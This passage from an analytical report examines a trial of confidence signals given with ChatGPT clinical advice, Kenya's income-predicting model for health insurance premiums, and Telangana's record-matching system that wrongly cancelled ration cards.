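- A statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes.
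- A numerical rating of the advice on the case in front of them, with a red, orange or green light.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases, or roughly half of the 28-point loss inferred from the 2025 trial. The confidence interval is consistent with anything from about a tenth of that loss to nearly all of it, and differences between the two trials add further uncertainty. Doctors always saw both cues together, so the trial did not test whether the light works without the accuracy statement.

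According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software uses the mean to set the signal. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. Even the green light comes with a standard safety warning.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 90%:

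| Confidence of the three models | Mean | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80%, 50% | 75% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 75% | 92% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the middle row, one model's rating is low, but the other two outweigh it. With two models at 100%, the light turns red only if the third is below 70%. Using the lowest rating instead of the mean would give more weight to a single low rating, but it would also produce more false alarms. A tuberculosis programme faces the same trade-off when it sets a threshold for X-ray scores.

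The confidence ratings share another weakness with those scores. A model that rates its confidence at 95% is not necessarily right 95% of the time. The rule compares this self-rating with accuracy measured on test questions rather than on patients in Lahore.

### When the models share a mistake

The three reviewing models in the registered design were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They come from different companies, which should help, but GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the three were outside reviewers.

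Suppose each model wrongly approves one in ten pieces of bad advice. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve only one in 1,000. If they all make the same mistakes, all three will approve one in ten, and the extra models don't help. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

When the models share a mistake, the light can make things worse. If all three gave a wrong diagnosis a score of 100%, the doctor would see green and have more reason to accept it than if she had seen no light. Local facts that are rare in the training data are a likely cause of shared mistakes. In Nairobi, an AI flagged an oxygen level that was normal for the city's altitude, and two more models that did not account for altitude would probably have agreed with it. The models also read the same notes, so if a nurse has typed the wrong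 weight for a child, all three will check the dose against that weight.

The errors in the 2026 trial were fairly easy for the models to detect because the researchers had planted them. GPT-5.1 could give the altered advice a low rating, as the other two models could, but it would be much less likely to do so for a mistake of its own. The 7.6 points therefore show that doctors respond usefully to a warning when the models can detect the error. The trial did not measure how often the models would detect the errors that ChatGPT makes in ordinary use, which a hospital would need to know before relying on the light.

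### From written cases to crowded clinics

Written cases let researchers give every doctor the same facts and the same error without harming patients. They work well for testing whether wrong advice can mislead trained doctors, but are poorly suited to estimating how often it will. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise cautions against applying results from simulated errors directly to practice.

Several differences between the trial and a clinic suggest that doctors would do worse in a clinic. According to the planted-error trial's registration, time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work fast can increase automation bias. The trial's time limit allowed 12.5 minutes per case, all of it for reading and thinking, while the median visit at Penda lasted 11 minutes, including talking to the patient and examining them. AI errors were also unusually common in the trial. A doctor who finds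 the AI wrong in half of cases will soon become suspicious, but one who has seen 50 good answers in a row may stop checking. If newer models make fewer mistakes, doctors could become more likely to stop checking.

Other differences make AI errors easier to catch in a clinic than in a written case. A doctor who doubts the AI's advice can ask the patient another question, repeat a measurement or order a test, and any of these may expose the mistake. She may also know the patient. In a written case she has only the facts on the page, though these are usually complete and correct, unlike many notes from a busy clinic.

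*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes from visits without it. A program did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. They took this as evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the AI's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if it had mostly agreed with them. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial did not test whether doctors would have caught them.

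The best field evidence on that point probably comes from an earlier version of Penda's AI Consult. Clinicians at least partly adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations the tool made during real visits.

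## Kenya's income-predicting model for health insurance

In October 2024 Kenya launched the Social Health Authority, a public insurer that charges each household a share of its income. The authority has no record of most households' income, because about 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy, as street traders or casual labourers for example, and have no payslip. It therefore uses a model to predict these households' income from how they live, and bills them based on the prediction.

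A laboratory test can reveal a misread chest X-ray, but a wrong income prediction usually stays hidden unless the household complains.

Membership in the previous insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF), was optional for informal workers, who paid a flat 500 shillings a month. Registration with the new authority is compulsory. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, a November 2026 guide to the system, a household now pays 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

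### From the questionnaire to the bill

Three news organisations, Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, investigated the system together and published their findings in May 2026. The main report, in The Elephant, describes the work of "Grace", one of roughly 100,000 community health volunteers. She registers people in a poor part of Nairobi, and it works like this:

1. Grace sits with a family at home and helps them fill in a form on a phone. It has dozens of questions, such as what the roof is made of, what kind of toilet they use and whether they own a radio.
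2. The software converts the answers into numbers and predicts the household's income.
3. It takes 2.75% of the prediction. The authority says it groups similar households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each band.
4. The family sees the bill. Most of Grace's clients get one for 650 shillings a month, or 7,800 a year.
5. The family pays for the whole year or in instalments. According to Pulse Kenya's *Non-salaried Kenyans risk 2% SHA penalty for delayed payments* (2026), people who choose instalments get cover only after paying four months' worth, which here is 2,600 shillings.

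Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living and has four children, was billed 650 shillings when she needed surgery on a broken leg. That bill implies a predicted household income of at least 23,600 shillings a month. Her friends could raise less than half of the 7,800 shillings she needed, and she went home and waited a week for the operation.

If Nduta and her children are the whole household, 23,600 shillings is about 4,700 each. Kenya's urban poverty line in 2021 was 7,193 shillings a month for an adult, and less for a child. So the model may well have placed the family below the poverty line and still produced a bill they could not pay, because the 2.75% rate applies to poor households too unless somebody sponsors them. Even a perfect model would not remove the part of the hardship that comes from the rate.

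The Elephant estimates that 650 shillings is 10% or more of the income of people below the poverty line. This estimate seems too high because it appears to compare a whole household's bill with a poverty line for one adult. For a family of four at the poverty line, the share would be between 2% and 3%.

### What the model calculates

Kenya's tool is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s for countries where few people have tax records. Governments mostly use it to decide who gets a benefit, and Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda have had versions. Kenya uses it to set health insurance premiums for nearly every household outside formal employment.

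Kenya's statistics bureau collected the training data in a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households. The survey recorded consumption, the value of everything a household uses, because people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings. The model is a linear regression, which multiplies the answer for each of 43 variables by a weight and adds up the results. It uses separate weights for rural and urban households.

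The sum is the logarithm of consumption per person. Developers often use logarithms for money because a few very rich households would otherwise dominate the calculation. It also means that each answer changes the prediction by a percentage. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.05, the model would predict about 5% more for a family with a radio than for an identical family without one. (That weight is invented, since the authority has not published the real ones.)

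R² measures a model's fit as the share of the variation in log consumption that it accounts for. When journalists rebuilt Kenya's model, R² was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones.

### Why the poorest households get bills that are too high

Two rural families could both have an iron roof, a pit latrine and a radio, even though one has a steady income and the other has just lost its main earner. Because they give the same answers, the model predicts the same income for both, somewhere between their true incomes, so the poorer family pays too much for health insurance and the richer one too little.

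The size of the error follows from R². Let y be the logarithm of a household's true consumption per person, p the model's prediction of y, and m the average of y across all households. An ordinary regression has these properties on the data used to fit it:

- The average of p is also m.
- The errors, y − p, are uncorrelated with p. The covariance of y and p therefore equals the variance of p.
- R² equals the variance of p divided by the variance of y.

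Now turn the question round and ask what prediction a household with a given true consumption gets on average. The slope of the best straight line from y to p is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of y. By the properties above, that is R². If the average prediction really does follow a straight line, then:

average p = m + R² × (y − m)

On average, the prediction is only R² times as far from the mean as the true value is. For a rural household that consumes half the typical amount, y − m is the logarithm of 0.5, or −0.693. Multiplying this by the R² of 0.46 gives −0.319, which converts back to 73% of typical consumption. The household is billed as if it consumed 73% of the typical amount instead of 50%, so its bill is about 45% too high.

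| True consumption | Rural prediction | Error in the rural bill | Urban prediction | Error in the urban bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of typical | 53% | 111% too high | 40% | 60% too high |
| Half of typical | 73% | 45% too high | 63% | 27% too high |
| Typical | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Twice typical | 138% | 31% too low | 158% | 21% too low |
| Four times typical | 189% | 53% too low | 250% | 38% too low |

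These figures leave out the 300-shilling minimum and any adjustment for bands. They are also averages, and individual households vary widely around them. The straight-line assumption is least certain for the very poor and the very rich.

A routine check could easily miss this problem. Among households with the same prediction, the average of y is close to that prediction, so an official who checks whether bills are right on average will find that they are. The error appears only when someone sorts households by their actual consumption, which the authority does not know.

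The authority could spread the predictions out by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R². Poor households would then get the right bill on average, but other errors would grow. In rural areas, the mean squared error would increase by a factor of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, and some ordinary families would get enormous bills because they own things that predict a high income. Only better information about each household reduces both kinds of error.

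### How journalists rebuilt and tested it

The government published the formula in its official gazette in March 2024, without the list of questions or the data behind it. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told The Elephant that the formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked for details of the model under Kenya's access-to-information law. The authority did not provide them, so the journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November the authority sent ten pages that named the survey, the variables and the type of regression, but left out the weights.

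That was enough for the team to reconstruct the model. They got the survey from the statistics bureau, matched the model's variables to the survey questions, and fitted separate rural and urban regressions to 80% of the households. They then predicted the consumption of the other 20% and compared the predictions with the survey data. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

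In its account of the method, Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

- The model overpredicted the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right.
- It underpredicted more than 60% of the wealthiest.
- Among the poorest 40% of households, the exclusion error was 39%. In other words, the model placed about four in ten of them above that group.
- Among the poorest quarter, it misplaced more than half.

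A lottery that picked 40% of households at random would miss 60% of the poorest 40%, so the model is clearly better than chance. It may also be typical of its kind. A report for Australia's aid agency found exclusion errors of 44% to 71% in four other countries, though different cut-offs make such figures hard to compare.

Poor families were most likely to be misjudged if they had something that usually goes with a higher income, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a prosperous county. In Murang'a County, an elderly farmer and his wife said in the survey that they sometimes skipped meals because they had too little food. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had completed a year of vocational school. The rebuilt model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

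The reconstruction may differ from the real system, because the authority could have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. Unlike the survey households, people who register are billed based on their answers, so they have a reason to leave out assets such as a cow or a fridge. If many do, fewer of them will pay too much than the audit suggests.

*Social protection in Kenya*, a 2025 working paper on a similar tool for the health ministry, reported an exclusion error of only 25.9% for the poorest 40%. That figure is now hard to rely on because Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, who wrote the paper, had it withdrawn in May 2026.

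### The warning before launch

The authority had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to examine the model. The journalists obtained its report, which dates from the end of September 2024, days before the launch. IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since the bureau collected the data. IDinsight wrote that, without new data, the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

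No new national survey was available, so the consultants proposed changes to the model. Their version first sorted households into low, middle and high incomes and then put each into a narrower band. It also had some fixed rules, such as putting any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work into the band for 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7%, but did not guarantee that the model as a whole would get better.

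In the journalists' tests, this version put 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households.

The journalists' result is weaker evidence against the fix than it appears, because they tested both versions against the 2021 survey. IDinsight had complained that this survey no longer matched the country, and had gathered its own newer data. A change that improved the model's fit to 2024 could worsen its fit to 2021. Only a test on recent household data could show which version was more accurate, and none has been published. The authority told the journalists in November 2025 that it was still using the original formula.

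### Old data and the limits of the method

A new survey would not fix the main problem the audit found. The journalists tested the model on households from the same survey they had used to build it, so the data was not out of date, but the model still overestimated the incomes of 80% of the poorest households. The error comes from the method and from the fact that things like a family's roof or radio are only loosely related to what it can spend.

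Outdated data can add to the model's errors. A family that has lost half its income still has the same roof and toilet, so its answers and its bill stay the same. If many families have become poorer, a new survey would lower the predictions for all households with similar answers, but it would not identify which ones had lost a job. The survey also included too few very poor households, which could distort the weights that matter most to them. Better sampling would help with that.

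More informative questions or records would reduce the error from the method. If R² for rural households rose from 0.46 to 0.8, a household at half the typical level would pay about 15% too much instead of 45%.

In February 2025 the government planned to use more records. Nairobi Wire's *Sick* (2025) reported that a new algorithm would compare people's answers with mobile-money transactions, electricity payments, vehicle registrations and tax files. The health minister presented it as a way to catch people who understated their wealth, and wanted the average premium to rise from 560 to 880 shillings a month. The same records could show that a family was poorer than its house suggested, but nobody seems to have proposed using them for that. The records can also be wrong or belong to someone else, as families in the Indian state of Telangana discovered when software linked theirs.

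An engineer who worked on the model gave The Elephant a similar picture of the government's priorities. When early revenue estimates came in, officials asked whether the model could have "a higher yield".

### Who could correct a bill

The design relied on people appealing bills that were too high. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on an early version of the tool, told the journalists that its designers had to choose which households to assess accurately. If they concentrated on the poor, they would undercharge more of the rich. The government preferred to assess the rich accurately. Khaoya reasoned that a rich person who was charged too little would never report it, while a poor person who was charged too much would appeal.

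The choice may not have achieved its aim, since the rebuilt model undercharged most of the wealthiest households. The reasoning also works only if poor people can appeal successfully. In January 2025 The Star (2025) reported that the authority typically did not consider appeals against premiums below 1,000 shillings a month. By the authority's count in May 2026, 92% of informal households were assessed at 850 shillings or less. If the limit still applied then, at least 92% of informal households had no practical way to correct a bill, presumably including almost all of the poor.

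Under such a limit, a family billed 580 shillings instead of 400 would have no right to a review, while a shopkeeper billed 2,900 instead of 2,000 could ask for one, even though both bills are 45% too high.

Florence Atieno, an unemployed mother in the Nairobi neighbourhood of Huruma, appealed against a premium of 6,600 shillings a year, or 550 a month. HapaKenya's *The SHA AI algorithm overcharges the poor while undercharging the rich* (2026) reports that the system rejected her appeal because the amount was too small to qualify for review. Lighthouse Reports adds that she was given no reason.

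Larger bills can be hard to change too. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyans concerned over SHA premiums, confusion on dependents* describes a woman whose retired parents each faced premiums of 20,000 to 25,000 shillings a year. She went from office to office to have the premiums reassessed and found the process slow and opaque. Filing an appeal is probably the easiest step, since K24 Digital reports that people can do it from a basic phone without internet access.

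Grace is better placed than an appeals officer to spot an error because she visits the home and can see whether the family has enough to eat. But she can only help enter the answers and cannot change the result. The authority could let volunteers like Grace refer a doubtful bill for review, with a note on what they saw. That would be safer than letting them set premiums, because neighbours would put heavy pressure on them to lower the amounts.

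The Ombudsman could order the release of information, which made the audit possible, but it had no power over bills. The public saw the audit's results only 19 months after the launch, when the authority had already assessed millions of people. A court came closer to stopping the system before it launched. In July 2024 the High Court struck down parts of the insurance law because the public had not had enough say in it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms*. An appeal court then suspended the ruling, and the launch went ahead.

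### The authority's reply

The authority did not answer the journalists' questions before publication, but responded publicly on 6 May 2026. Nairobi Leo's *SHA Responds to Africa Uncensored Documentary on MTI System* has the fullest text of the response. The authority argued that the old system had been worse for the poor, because a flat 500 shillings was 5% of an income of 10,000, while someone earning a million paid 0.17%. It also said that it had consulted universities and outside experts, that other countries use proxy means tests, and that it would make appeals simpler and faster.

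As evidence that the tool protects poorer households, it published the spread of monthly premiums, which Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, reports:

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of informal households |
|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% |
| 501–850 | 47% |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| 3,500 or more | 0.4% |

These figures show that most bills are low, but not that they are correct. Most informal workers have low incomes, so even a bad model would produce mostly low bills. To check that the bills are correct, the authority would have to compare premiums with what households actually consume, for example by interviewing a random sample of a few hundred households in detail. This would be a local validation, like those hospitals can do with imported software, and it would cost a national insurer little.

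The policy of charging the lowest rate in each band is a better defence. The audit did not include it, and it should reduce some overcharging, depending on how wide the bands are. If a band ran from 500 to 850 shillings and everyone in it paid 500, a family placed in that band whose correct premium was 350 would still pay 43% too much.

### Whether the alternatives are better

The authority is probably right about the flat fee. Suppose the typical rural household has an income of 20,000 shillings a month, and the model makes the average error derived above:

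| Monthly income | Correct premium | Premium from the model | Old flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 550 | 550 | 500 |
| 40,000 | 1,100 | 757 | 500 |
| 80,000 | 2,200 | 1,041 | 500 |

Under the model, the two poorest households pay less than they did under the flat fee and the two richest pay more, though the differences are much smaller than the law was meant to produce. A poor family could decline to join the old scheme, but the new one is compulsory and adds penalties for late payment. A family whose income is greatly overestimated can also pay more than 500.

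Kenya has tried letting local people identify poor households. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim, Mbau and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 23 officials, volunteers and others involved in a programme that paid NHIF premiums for poor households between 2020 and 2022. The national plan was to use a standard means test, but the test was not ready, and county governments insisted on choosing the households themselves.

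The results were poor. Volunteers were unsure of the criteria and worked on paper. Some registered people in markets instead of visiting homes. One December, counties had 24 hours to submit their lists. One official with a quota of 28,000 poor households found only 18,000. Another interviewee said that the same person could qualify in one county and not in the next. The counties submitted about 1.5 million households. NHIF registered 882,291 of them after removing duplicates, people who already had insurance and entries that did not match official records.

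An official told Maritim and colleagues that this experience was one reason for adopting a formula. The study did not measure how many of the chosen households were poor, so it cannot show that the formula is more accurate. Haste and politics also caused much of the trouble, and a slower process might have gone better. Maritim and colleagues recommend having the community check the results of a digital tool. Neighbours may know that a family has lost its main earner, which questions about its roof would not show.

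A newer option is to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile-phone use. Togo's government used a model that did this in 2020 to decide who would receive emergency cash during the pandemic. Emily Aiken and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) found that the model missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area would have. It missed more of them than a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

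The case for using phone data is weaker in Kenya than in Togo. Kenya already has a questionnaire, so phone data would have to improve on that rather than on a map. People without phones leave no records, and a participant in Maritim and colleagues' workshop said that most of the poorest Kenyans have no phone. A mistake in Kenya could also put someone in debt, whereas in Togo it meant they missed a payment.

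### What has happened since May 2026

The authority does not appear to have changed the model. In a notice of 31 July 2026, it told informal workers to complete the same means test, and the November guide describes the same assessment. It is unclear whether the 1,000-shilling limit on appeals still applies.

The notice also warned of a 2% penalty on unpaid contributions, which the guide says is charged monthly. Members must clear the whole debt before the insurance fund will pay for their care again. They can still get free basic care at dispensaries and health centres, and up to 24 hours of emergency treatment. For those who cannot pay a year's premium at once, the authority offers instalments through a government loan at 8% annual interest, according to Pulse Kenya's *Cannot Afford SHIF Contributions?*. If a premium is set too high, the loan lets the member pay it over time but slightly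 increases the total.

Most informal workers pay nothing. Kenya's Ministry of Health, in its *Regulatory Impact Statement for the Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024*, expected their contributions to rise from about 5.5 billion shillings a year to 56 billion. The Standard's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* reports that the authority collected 6.1 billion from them in its first 15 months, or about 4.9 billion a year, which is less than before the reform.

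Overcharging is unlikely to be the only cause of missed payments, since The Star reports that 80% of those who owed the old flat fee could not pay it every month either. But it weakens the financial case for preferring to overcharge the poor, because a family that could afford 300 shillings may pay nothing if billed 650.

The government can pay the premiums of the poorest households. In a 2024 statement, Kenya's Ministry of Health estimated that this would cost 45 billion shillings. By December 2025, the state and other sponsors had paid 194 million shillings for 294,583 members. About 5.2 million Kenyan households live below the poverty line. The ministry has decided to use existing welfare registers to find the first recipients, so a poor family missing from those registers will still owe the premium the model calculates.

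## Linked government records and food rations in Telangana, India

Officials in the southern Indian state of Telangana use records that government departments already hold about a family, such as a vehicle registration or a property tax record, to judge who is eligible for subsidised food and other welfare. Kenya's insurer, by contrast, predicts a household's income from things like its roof and toilet. Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, joins records on more than 30 million residents from as many as 30 databases into one profile per person. The main danger is that the software attaches an accurate record to the wrong person.

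India's food security law entitles about two-thirds of the population to cheap grain. In Telangana a family can get a food security card, usually called a ration card, if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a town. The state also excludes families that own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, or that have a member in a regular job.

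*How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that Posidex Technologies built the system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year, and by 2018 most of its welfare schemes used it.

Officially, a person still made the decision. Officials had to check documents and visit applicants as before, but they also had to look up whether the system approved the applicant. They could accept its result, which took much less work, or reject it by supplying reasons and evidence. Officials told The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists who took part in the investigation, that they simply turned down anyone the algorithm classified as rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth".

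### How the software matches records

Many of Telangana's databases have no identity number in common, so a computer has to match people's records by name and address, which clerks have recorded in different ways. In a 2024 technical explainer, Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna", who may appear in another database as "N Radha Muralee Krishna". A program that looked for identical spellings would treat these as two people.

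Entity resolution is the task of deciding by software whether such records belong to the same person. It usually works like this:

1. **Cleaning.** The software puts names and addresses into a common format, for example by removing stray punctuation.
2. **Choosing candidate pairs.** Telangana had more than 380 million records, which make about 72 quadrillion possible pairs. The software therefore compares only records that already have something in common, such as a district or the start of a name.
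3. **Scoring.** A model compares the two records in each pair and scores how likely they are to belong to the same person. Telangana seems to use name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, though some databases lack the last three.
4. **Applying a threshold.** The software treats any pair that scores above a set level as a match.
5. **Grouping.** It gathers the matching records into one profile.

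Amnesty pieced together Telangana's list of fields from a presentation that the state gave to the World Bank. The exact design is secret.

Matching software links some records that belong to different people if its threshold is low, and misses some that belong to the same person if it is high. Common names make the threshold harder to set. The software has to allow for differences in how clerks record a name, such as a missing middle name, or it will miss many true matches. But "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" may be one man or two, and if the vehicle register has no date of birth or father's name, the software has little other information to tell which.

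### Why most flagged households may own no car

Suppose the state checks 1,000,000 poor households, of which 1% own a car. The software finds 95% of the car owners and wrongly links a car to 2% of the other households.

| | Own a car | Own no car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged as car owners | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |

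About 68% of the households flagged as car owners do not own a car. The matcher classifies 98% of all households correctly, but so few poor households own cars that the false links outnumber the true ones. For the same reason, a clinic that screens a village where few people are ill can get more false positives than true ones.

Telangana's government has said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. The state has not published the data needed to tell whether a "case" means any household checked or only a flagged one. Under the first definition, the hypothetical matcher would also easily meet the 5% standard. Under the second, the real system is far more accurate than the hypothetical one.

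A higher threshold would greatly reduce false accusations. Suppose the software then found only 80% of car owners but wrongly linked 0.2% of households without a car. It would flag 9,980 households, 20% of which own no car. An extra 1,500 car owners would keep their cheap rice, but 17,820 fewer families without a car would be falsely accused.

Amnesty argues that governments have a reason to prefer the lower threshold, because they need to find enough fraud to justify the system's cost. Telangana's presentation to the World Bank covered financial savings first and false accusations much later. This doesn't prove that the state set its threshold too low, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

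### The case of Bismillah Bee

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw until he fell ill with mouth cancer. Their old ration card let them buy up to 12 kg of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

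The authorities had cancelled the family's card in 2016, before raising any question about a car. She applied for a new one, and they left the application undecided for four years. In 2021 they rejected it because of the car.

The procedure at that stage gave several officials a chance to notice the mistake. Telangana Today says a revenue inspector was supposed to verify each pending application and a more senior officer was supposed to review it. Field staff were to make enquiries and upload a report. Bee says that nobody came to her house. According to The Hans India's *Hyderabad*, the state rejected 106,818 applications that July, and a fact-finding team from two advocacy groups concluded that officials had rejected people without visiting them. An official replied anonymously that the applicants were ineligible, for example because they were not below the poverty line, and that many had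 moved and their details were unclear.

With help from ASEEM, a Hyderabad charity, Bee then obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. The officials agreed that the algorithm had made an error but still refused her a card, now saying that her family earned too much. The journalists found that this was also untrue. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024.

By the end, the officials knew that the match was wrong, had the proof and had the authority to overrule it, but they showed no wish to put her back on the list. Automation bias alone therefore does not explain what happened.

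The state also rejected a ration card application from Maher Bee's family in 2021, on the grounds that they had a four-wheeler. Her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. In November 2023, the state's High Court declared her eligible for a card whenever the government next issued new ones. The government's published count of new cards begins on 26 January 2025, 14 months after the ruling.

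### How many families wrongly lost their cards

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika was not responsible for all of these cancellations, because it did not exist until 2016. The Caravan reports that the state, in a court affidavit of June 2020, called most of the cancelled cards "bogus" or "duplicate". The state had found many of these by adding people's Aadhaar numbers to its ration lists. Aadhaar is India's national identity number, linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. Matching Aadhaar numbers finds cards that share a number, whereas Samagra Vedika guesses whether similar names belong to the same person.

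There is no public breakdown of how many cards the state cancelled by each method. Reported totals also differ. The Supreme Court used a figure of 1.9 million, and Deccan Herald gave 2.1 million in its report of the same hearing.

The best evidence on mistakes comes from the official re-check that followed. By July 2022:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications for a re-check | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
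| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The state therefore approved 7.5% of the applications it had processed. If it approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back.

Pulitzer Center treats 7.5% as a minimum for the share of cards wrongly rejected, but the true share could be lower or higher. It could be lower because people who knew they qualified had more reason to apply than people who had held two cards, and because some families may have been ineligible in 2016 but poor by 2022. It could be higher because some eligible families had probably moved or never heard about the re-check, and officials may have rejected other valid applications, as they did Bee's. It is safe to conclude that thousands of families lost food they were entitled to, and that the software was not always the cause.

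### The Supreme Court's order

S. Q. Masood, an activist at ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court, which dismissed the case on the ground that the COVID-19 lockdown was over. He appealed. In the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), an order dated 27 April, two judges gave the state three instructions:

- Conduct a field verification of every card it had cancelled under directives that the national government issued in 2016.
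- Consider requests from people who had lost their cards "without undue delay".
- File an affidavit from its most senior civil servant on what field checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling the cards.

The order does not mention Samagra Vedika, although the petitioner's lawyer told the court that the state had relied on a computer algorithm. The News Minute reports that the judges heard of 17 parameters behind the cancellations. The judges objected to the timing, telling the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*). When the state's lawyer said that people could apply again, one of the judges answered, "first you cancel the cards and now you say apply again" (WebJosh, *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*). The judges did not rule on whether a government may use such software.

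The judges wanted officials to check all the cancelled cards, but the state's published figures cover only applications, which suggests that the state mostly waited for people to come forward. In January 2024, Masood told South First that the Supreme Court was still hearing the case (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024).

### Checking before removal and appealing after it

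A field check may use the same evidence as an appeal and reach the same answer, but a family whose card stays valid during the check continues to receive subsidised food, which Bee went without for more than seven years.

The two also place the burden of proof on different people. The state already has the car's registration number and the registered owner's address, so an official could compare them with the applicant's details, or visit and look for the car. After a removal, the family has to disprove a match it has never seen, and no government office issues a certificate that a household owns no car. Bee needed a charity's help just to find out which car she had been matched to.

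Appeals also help only the people who file them. In Telangana, there were about a quarter as many applications for a re-check as cancelled cards. In the example above, if a quarter of the 19,800 wrongly flagged families appealed and all of them won, 14,850 would still have no card.

Visiting everyone the software flagged would protect all 19,800, provided the visits were done competently. It would take 29,300 visits, less than 3% of the number needed to visit every household. Used this way, the software saves officials a great deal of work by narrowing down whom to visit. Most of the benefit is lost if they make decisions from the flag alone, without a visit.

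Colin Gonsalves, the lawyer who argued Masood's case, believes the law already requires such a check. In DW's *The link between India's biometric ID scheme and starvation*, he says officials must tell a family that they suspect its card is bogus and will visit to check.

### The state's case

Deccan Chronicle's *Feeding The Dead Under PDS Costs State Heavily* reports that India's national auditor found 83,545 ineligible ration cards in Telangana, including 309 cases of people collecting rations in the names of the dead. The auditor attributed this to a lack of regular checks of the ration lists and put the irregular spending in 2021–22 at 1.39 billion rupees (about $17 million). The audit covered 2019 to 2022, when Samagra Vedika was already in wide use. The state therefore had good reason to look for ineligible cardholders, but the system had left many of them on the lists while rejecting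 people like Bee.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology, also defended the system by telling Al Jazeera that officials had misused their discretion under the old method of in-person checks, which had led to corruption. This is a serious concern, since an inspector who can cancel a family's rations can also demand a bribe not to. A database match at least gives a supervisor something to compare with the inspector's report. But this argument supports using both database matches and in-person checks, and Ranjan himself said that field checks had further improved accuracy.

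Ranjan told South First that the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that the journalists had found only one genuine applicant whom the state had excluded. The 95% figure seems to describe sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how many honest families the system flags. His second claim is hard to reconcile with the 15,471 applications that the state had approved on a re-check, even if many of those involved other kinds of mistake. The journalists had also confirmed three wrong matches.

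Posidex advertises that its product can save a state government a few billion rupees a year by finding "leakages". Any such figure could be misleading, because the state saves as much by refusing rice to a poor widow as by refusing it to a car owner. A figure for real savings would have to exclude the money saved by removing eligible families.

Outsiders have not been able to test the software. The state refused the journalists' request for the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty spent a year trying to audit EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based. It planned to submit invented records and see which ones the program joined, but access cost too much. An auditor also cannot rebuild a commercial matching program from a public survey, the way journalists rebuilt Kenya's insurance formula.

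### Changes in Telangana since 2024

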